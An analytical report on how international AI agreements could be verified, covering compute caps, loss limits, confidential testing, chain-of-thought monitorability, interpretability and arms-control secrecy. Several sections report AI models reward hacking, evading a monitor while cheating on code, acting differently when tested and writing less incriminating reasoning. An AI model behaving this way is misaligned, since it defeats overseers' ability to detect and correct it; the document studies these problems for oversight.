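A group of 128 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP by itself. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a much lower cap would require smaller groups.

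Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably limit connections with minor changes to existing technology. They think inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring but wouldn't need to see any code. The main technical risk is that researchers are learning to train models across distant sites with less communication.

The slow connection would also hamper reinforcement learning, because new weights would take two days to arrive if the limit applied in both directions. A developer would have to train on attempts from an older version of the model, keep the whole process within one small group, or ask for an exemption. The limit would matter far less to a company that only serves finished models. Scher and Thiergart also discuss inference-only chips, which would go further by building the restriction into the hardware. These chips would take longer to develop, and their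 owner could never use them for training.

### Arithmetic that suits the check

Cryptographic proofs favor whole-number arithmetic. Sable's integer model ran at 79 percent of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version, and the proof took about 50 times as long as running the model. Many developers already store weights as small integers to save memory, but the serving software often converts them back to floating point before multiplying, so integer storage alone doesn't make a model ready for proofs.

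Re-execution favours a smaller change in how servers scale 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range, so servers multiply values by a scale factor to make them fit. Some servers calculate a single factor from the whole batch, so one customer's text can affect how the values for another's are rounded. Xin and colleagues say batch-invariant serving requires factors that the operator fixes in advance or the server calculates separately for each token. The experiments on exact replay found no influence from the content of other requests, so the problem depends on the server's configuration. An operator could often avoid it without giving up 8-bit numbers.

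### Verifiers may adapt first

Inspectors could probably check a good deal of inference without requiring any of these changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* got exact matches from unmodified serving software, given a record of the conditions. Cankaya's design for network taps and re-execution is also meant to fit existing data centres within months. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as site visits by inspectors, can often replace technology that isn't ready. They also thought that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in under two years, then fit it to chips already in use.

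Rough arithmetic suggests that the pressure might be weak. For a large sample of very long requests, imitating the chip's rounding raises the number of server CPUs the verifier needs from about 275 to 2,750. Deterministic software that let the verifier skip the imitation would save at most about 2,500 CPUs. On fully loaded servers, the method of Xin and colleagues reduced output by about 6 percent. At a site with 200,000 AI chips, that is the output of 12,000 chips, and each chip costs far more than a CPU. The fourth premise, that the saving on verification exceeds the loss in performance, therefore fails for deterministic serving, at least if the saving has to come from using fewer CPUs for replay.

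The fifth premise, that developers adapt before verifiers do, also looks doubtful. Between January and November 2026, researchers found ways to reduce the slowdown caused by deterministic serving from more than half to a few percent in favourable cases. In June, the software that imitates Nvidia's rounding removed much of the need for deterministic serving. As the slowdown and the benefit to inspectors both shrink, a developer's own interest in debugging and stable training may decide whether it adopts deterministic serving.

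The pressure would be stronger where verifiers have no good substitute. The rounding software doesn't yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models. To check those, a verifier would have to use and trust the same type of chip as the prover. Nobody can reconstruct training records that a developer never kept, and replay can't show whether an undeclared job ran on the same chips. A treaty would therefore have more reason to require records, repeatable training operations and restricted connections than batch-invariant serving.

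### How a limit on pretraining loss could favour reinforcement learning

The quantity an agreement limits can influence development more than the inspection method does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. This loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

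Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the key passage, in which Pachocki expects major new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

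A limit on loss, unlike a cap on FLOP, would not become looser as developers learned to pretrain more efficiently. This matters because pretraining loss has been falling faster. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

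Pachocki cautions that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the period he named, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models become more aware of when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also acknowledges its test set is small.

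Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks.

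| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly equal losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores differ by as much as 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

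A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a cap might encourage developers to pretrain smaller models and then train them more heavily, and possibly less safely. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, even if the grader has misjudged it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same exchange that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A shift towards reinforcement learning would also make inspection harder, because a training transcript covers it less well than pretraining, especially when the model uses live tools.

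Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. On those figures, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress, though the uncertainty range for the remaining rate is 35 to 75 percent of the original. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading closed models. The data also come from a period without a cap, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

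OpenAI's history suggests how far that effort could go. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would therefore have slowed OpenAI little before 2026, but it could slow the company considerably now.

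Verifying a loss limit would require correcting for how companies divide text into tokens, because the number of tokens affects the average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 130, the average is 0.69, and that model appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim raised this objection because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Ivanov corrected for the difference and found that the type of test text had little effect on his result.

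The parties could agree on such a correction and run the test on a secret text in a trusted cluster. They would also have to guard against developers who made a model's loss worse than its abilities would suggest. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

Faisal reports that Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would rather pace development using three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. A score for the finished model wouldn't favour reinforcement learning over pretraining, though developers would have a motive to hold down scores on the chosen benchmarks. Neither chip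 counts nor the model's weights would show how much AI was speeding up research, so the auditors would need internal records and access to staff.

The same proposal cites Dario Amodei's idea that companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of similar concerns. To check a waiting period, a verifier would need a dated commitment to the finished weights and complete logs of which model handled the company's research requests. The rule would reward thorough record-keeping, but the developer could still train the model however it liked.

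## Whether verification would also favour models people can understand

A developer could pass verification checks even if its own engineers couldn't explain any of its model's answers. Suppose the model does all its reasoning in long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Meters could still account for every operation in its training, and a trusted cluster could re-run 300 segments of the training transcript and get matching weights each time. The chips could attest that they ran approved software, and replay could confirm that the declared model wrote every sampled answer.

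The checks concern how the developer made the model and which chips ran it. An inspector can complete them without knowing what the model would do in a new situation, and designers of confidential checks try to keep inspectors from learning this. Even after years of inspections, a foreign verifier could know less about a model's behaviour than a paying customer does. In Cankaya's design, the verifier gets hashes and a list of which ones passed. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that one statement is true.

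Inspectors could still examine a model while its weights stay secret, though. The trusted cluster holds the weights while it re-runs the work, so it could also run software that examines the model's internal calculations, and release only a verdict. Baker and colleagues observe that, whatever the rule, much of the verifier's job is to identify which models, data and code the developer used, so that inspectors can run the tests they want. The treaty's requirements would determine whether anyone used this access to study how a model reasons.

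### Rules that would need an intelligible model

A cap on FLOP gives nobody a reason to look inside the model. At first sight, a rule that developers must test their models before release doesn't either, because a tester only needs to ask the model questions and read its answers.

A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system won't cause a particular harm given how people will use it. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development and deployment based on international approval of a safety case. They analysed a cap on pretraining compute as a stand-in, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss that rule in detail.

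The developer of a weak model can argue that it isn't capable of the harm, and ordinary tests may be enough to support that. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that it won't do the harm it could do, or that someone would notice in time. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a version of the second argument, in which the developer would show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor can understand what it writes. The most advanced systems would then have to keep reasoning in readable text. If they stopped, developers would have to change the training or build another model to translate the reasoning.

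States could also limit hidden reasoning directly, for example by restricting how much calculation a model may do before it writes something down.

### Certifying a test without handing over the weights

A state might want proof that a rival's model passed a safety test, while the rival refuses to let the weights out of its hands. Commitments and a sealed computer can satisfy both:

1. The developer commits to the weights by handing over their hash.
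2. The evaluator commits to the test questions but keeps them secret, so that the developer can't train the model to answer them.
3. Both sides approve the program that will run the test and score the answers.
4. The developer loads the weights, and the evaluator loads the questions, into a trusted execution environment or a cluster that both sides guard. It checks the hashes, runs the test and releases only the score.
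5. Inspectors later check that the model serving customers has the same hash, using attestation or replay.

Without the last step, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and reasoning time that a company gives its deployed model, so the parties would have to fix those too. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this technology soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Liang and colleagues propose proofs of test scores, which could replace the sealed computer but would require much more computation.

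A certified result is only as informative as the test, however good the certificate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous reply. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of replies are dangerous. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300,000 dangerous replies.

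Test questions are not a random sample, and a model may recognise them. Dong argues that verification has to be continuous rather than a one-off certificate, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at such an early stage that verifiers may be unable to check many important properties even after engineers have solved the security problems.

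Testing a model by asking it questions seems to have given misleading results in one case. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity material. They found, partly by studying individual neurons, that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. If a treaty required developers to remove such knowledge and inspectors checked only by asking questions, they could certify models that still contained it. A required evaluation might therefore need a model whose internal workings inspectors can understand.

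### Why some models reason in plain language

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's written chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why this text is informative.

In a transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information can flow only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can carry out one step of an argument and that the model has 100 layers. An argument of 1,000 steps then takes ten passes, so the model has to write something down at least nine times. People can usually read these notes because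 the model learned to write from human text.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those on which it tends to do so. Monitoring the written reasoning is useful in both cases. For example, models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. But monitoring can support a strong claim of safety only when the model needs to write out its reasoning. A model that can work out a harmful action without notes may leave a chain of thought that looks innocent. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

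The paper lists several ways developers could lose this advantage. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so with enough of it the notes may drift away from ordinary English. Training a model to write notes that look good may teach it to write reassuring ones. Some experimental models pass their internal vectors, the lists of numbers that their layers calculate, straight into the next round of reasoning, so they might never have to put that reasoning into words.

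### Astra and OpenAI's measurements

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had taken a step in that direction with GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the model reportedly uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. It runs layers repeatedly before writing a token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This repetition can also let a smaller, cheaper model perform like a larger one. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, this step might be the worst development so far for AI safety and security.

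OpenAI's Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he didn't deny the use of recurrence. In the illustration above, doubling the depth to 200 steps would reduce the minimum number of notes from nine to four. The model would still have to write notes, but a monitor would see fewer of its steps.

The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, in which OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard tests. When Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less incriminating information. The post predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purpose OpenAI now relies on it for. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) notes that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. If so, a model's score on a safety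 test could improve while the evidence behind it got weaker.

OpenAI had been more optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. A model without that ability can't easily keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but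 concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that the lower a model's perplexity after pretraining, the more the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. The proposed limit on how low pretraining loss can go might therefore help to keep models reasoning in writing. But it would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which can give models more control over what they write. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. A treaty could require such reports even if the parties couldn't agree on a limit.

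### What readable reasoning costs

A model's written reasoning takes time and computing power to produce, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten it. A treaty that counted inference toward a cap on operations would give them another reason.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. They had another model grade the reasoning from 0 to 4, adapting a method that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) developed at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The grade combines legibility (whether a person can follow the text) with coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). On a set of difficult science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

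A second round of training then rewarded reasoning from which a reader could predict the answer. For each question, the model made several attempts, and a program calculated

reward = ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) ÷ length of the answer in tokens

Here p₁ is the probability of an answer given its own reasoning, and p₂ is the average probability of the same answer given the reasoning from each of the attempts. Suppose there are four attempts, and the first one's answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the others'. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 given any of the four attempts' reasoning, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond what was in the question.

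This training restored some of the lost readability and gave back some of the savings from shorter reasoning.

| Test | Lost readability restored | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 24% | 73% |

If the first round of training had cut a typical chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 600 (invented figures), keeping 80 percent of the savings would leave it at about 680. The developer would generate about 13 percent more reasoning text to recover a little over half of the lost readability on the science questions. That is a moderate increase, and Anwar and colleagues found that their training preserved or improved performance on the other two tests. A treaty could plausibly persuade developers to accept it, though the increase would be noticeable to a company running hundreds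 of thousands of chips.

Making a model's reasoning readable is harder when the model has learned to hide it. The researchers trained a smaller model to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor, which then caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the corrective training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, and false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. It still missed most of the cheating, so an inspector couldn't rely on this training for a model whose developer wanted it to deceive. Emmons and colleagues likewise describe their grades as complementing, not replacing, tests against deliberately evasive models.

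### Networks with most of their connections removed

Readable notes show what a model writes about its reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the calculations themselves by finding the circuits, or groups of connected parts, that carry out a task.

In an ordinary transformer, almost every part of one layer connects to every part of the next, which makes circuits hard to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

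The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

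Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. The researchers saw that it averages a signal over all the preceding text, and predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and the same method also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This is intelligibility in the strict sense, because people used their understanding of the model to predict a failure that nobody had observed. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret.

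Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Better software could narrow the gap, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult.

A cap on FLOP would make matters worse, because under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that chose a sparse design could only match an ordinary model trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴. No saving on inspections could make up for that. In the earlier example, a developer with a billion-dollar computing budget saved at most $60 million a year by choosing an easier-to-verify design, but it would have to spend between $100 billion and $1 trillion to get the same ability from a sparse model.

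Sparse models might still help inspectors indirectly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. They changed a signal in the sparse model and translated it back, which made the ordinary model more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. They suggest training a bridged model for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, and using it in a safety case. The developer could then keep its ordinary model and use the extra computing to study that one behaviour.

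### Ordinary neurons may be easier to read than researchers thought

Special architectures would matter less if people could understand ordinary models as they are. For years, many researchers believed this wasn't possible, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

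In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. His preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. About 90 percent of these signals had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He presents the new view as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

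Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements from a newer Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given only a description, another model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing a passage that would activate the neuron from random text.

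Others have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as those built with sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

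Being able to read individual neurons does not make a whole model readable, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. As models get larger, the share they need falls but the number rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it grows from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A full account of a 1,000-token answer from the largest model would therefore cover 286 million activations. No inspector could read that many, so the verifier would have to use automated tools and trust them.

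The connections between neurons may also be harder to read than the neurons themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects some of the techniques to carry over.

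Neurons show promise for inspection, but their usefulness varies by task. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that someone had trained further. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than software trained for that purpose.

If the neuron findings hold up, inspectors could learn more from the models developers already build. A treaty that required some degree of interpretability would then be easier to satisfy but would do less to change how developers design models. The verifier would have to do most of the adapting, and would need good analysis software and a secure place to run it on the real weights.

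### Few proposals for treaty terms

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a treaty that requires readable reasoning or interpretable structure. Korbak and colleagues address their recommendations to companies. They want developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if its model's reasoning became harder to read, or publicly explain why it chose an architecture without readable reasoning.

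They also give a reason to be cautious about firmer rules. An unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out some ways of training a model's reasoning directly that might make the model much safer. A treaty would be harder to revise than a company's policy.

Pachocki's "common limits" on perplexity come closest to such a term, because they depend on milestones in understanding and monitoring AI, but he proposed them for companies. He also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. The whitelist of approved training methods in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could enforce this by leaving out architectures that reason in vectors,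 although keeping models readable isn't the list's purpose.

If a treaty graded chains of thought, developers would have a reason to train their models to earn good grades. Korbak and colleagues warn that shaping a chain of thought directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, which could undermine the purpose of grading it. Anwar and colleagues kept the monitor's verdicts out of their training partly for this reason.

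A limit on depth would be easier to check. The declared code specifies the number of layers and how often the model repeats them before writing a token, and replay can confirm that the developer ran that code. The verifier could count both much as it counts operations. But depth is only a rough guide to hidden reasoning. OpenAI's November findings suggest that better pretraining also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit as models improved, as they would with a cap on FLOP.

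## Secrecy, money and power: the wider costs and who bears them

Engineers can reduce the amount of computing that verification requires, but a government may still refuse a fast, inexpensive check because of what inspectors might learn or who would control the equipment.

### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms because inspectors would see too much. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could reach the same outcome for less by agreeing to limits. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state could dispel that fear by giving the other side's inspectors enough access. But with that access, someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

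An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be thorough enough that cheating doesn't pay. They must also reveal little enough that the inspecting side wouldn't do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned. Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for later gains, a state will comply if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

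Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. A successful effort becomes known anyway, so the term in brackets is the total chance that the other side finds out. S is what the agreement saves the two sides compared with an arms race, which is the most a cheater could lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and k is the cost of the effort.

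Suppose that S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ, the chance that a secret effort succeeds, is 10 percent (all invented figures). Inspectors then need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an effort. If inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would expose too many other secrets, the two sides can agree on any level between 44 and 60 percent. But if λ were 15 percent, inspectors would need a 76 percent chance of detection, and no level of inspection would suit both sides. Faster AI progress could have this effect by shortening the time a cheater needs.

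The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on them, and an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the results to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure indicates the stakes but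 doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### What inspectors of AI might learn

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the trade-off is worse for things that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products, because inspectors have to look harder for them. It is also worse when other secrets are nearby and for closed states, which have more to hide.

AI does badly on most of these counts. A developer can't take back weights that someone has copied. A training method may be even easier to steal, since an expert could read the code and remember the main idea. Baker and colleagues consider a record of how chips were used much more sensitive than a list of who owns them, because the record would include weights and algorithms. A rival could use the ownership list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same danger when they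 told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Armed forces may still refuse to disclose where their AI chips are. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests exploring data centres built in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places after both sides had inspected them. Monitoring equipment inside would report on the computing without revealing the location. Governments may also want to hide weakness, since an accurate count of chips could expose a state that had exaggerated its strength in AI.

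### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

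| | Few other uses | Used throughout the military and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

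Three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a banned weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

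Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone". Inspectors could tell whether a system was military only with access to its inner workings, and states will use AI so widely that they will refuse that access.

That forecast concerns military applications, so it applies less directly to a limit on training. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP covers every training run, a verifier doesn't have to decide whether a model is military or civilian. The secrecy problem remains, because the cap would have to cover military data centres too. Baker and colleagues also point out that small models may be enough for many weapons, and a cap on large runs wouldn't affect those models.

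*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting any code, but only after the harm has occurred.

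### Jointly trusted data centres

Confidential checking is meant to avoid the trade-off between inspection and secrecy by releasing only a verdict. Cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can all help do this. If a check needs the real weights, the two sides also have to agree on where the computer is kept and who guards it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre, run by a third country or an international institution and monitored by both sides. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. This would protect the verifier's secret safety tests as well as the prover's weights. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the centre if someone attacked it. The host would gain little power, especially if several countries each hosted a centre and none could threaten to shut down the whole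 service.

The parties could go further and train or run ordinary models there. Verifiers would then have fewer sites to watch, and a state that abandoned the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed abroad. Two rivals could increase that risk at the same pace, for example by each moving another 5 percent of their chips every year.

According to the same report, construction could start immediately, but nobody has published a robust solution to the security problems the builders would face. A centre holding the best models of two rival powers would be a very attractive target. The report treats the feasibility of such a centre as a major question on which the future of AI verification depends, so the reply to Coe and Vaynman still needs further research.

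An automated test may sometimes give an ambiguous result, and a human assessor will have to look. Unlike a computer's memory, the assessor's can't be wiped afterwards. The report discusses barring assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which the report describes as unworkable in most cases.

Others would accept much more exposure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine hardware. They might also direct a company's own AI agents to search its data for possible violations. This approach needs little new technology, and the article argues that a joint slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. But by Coe and Vaynman's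 reasoning, such broad access would give governments a reason to refuse.

### Money and time

Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of inspection out of their model because it is usually negligible beside the cost of arms. AI could be an exception if existing chips turned out to be too insecure to verify and had to be replaced. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023, and sales have grown rapidly since. The $120 billion is more than 4 percent of the world's military spending in 2016, which Coe and Vaynman put at $2.7 trillion.

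Adding equipment beside the chips should cost much less. Cankaya's upper limit for network taps and re-execution is 10 percent of the hardware's cost, and ideally 1 percent. For the same 4 million chips, that comes to $12 billion, or ideally $1.2 billion. These figures are engineering targets, not supplier prices.

Baker and colleagues say that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one device per server rack would require far fewer, but the measurements would be less precise. If each rack held 32 chips, for example, 2 million chips would need 62,500 devices. Trusted clusters would add work, even if the parties needed only a few. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves open how much its network equipment would cost at full scale.

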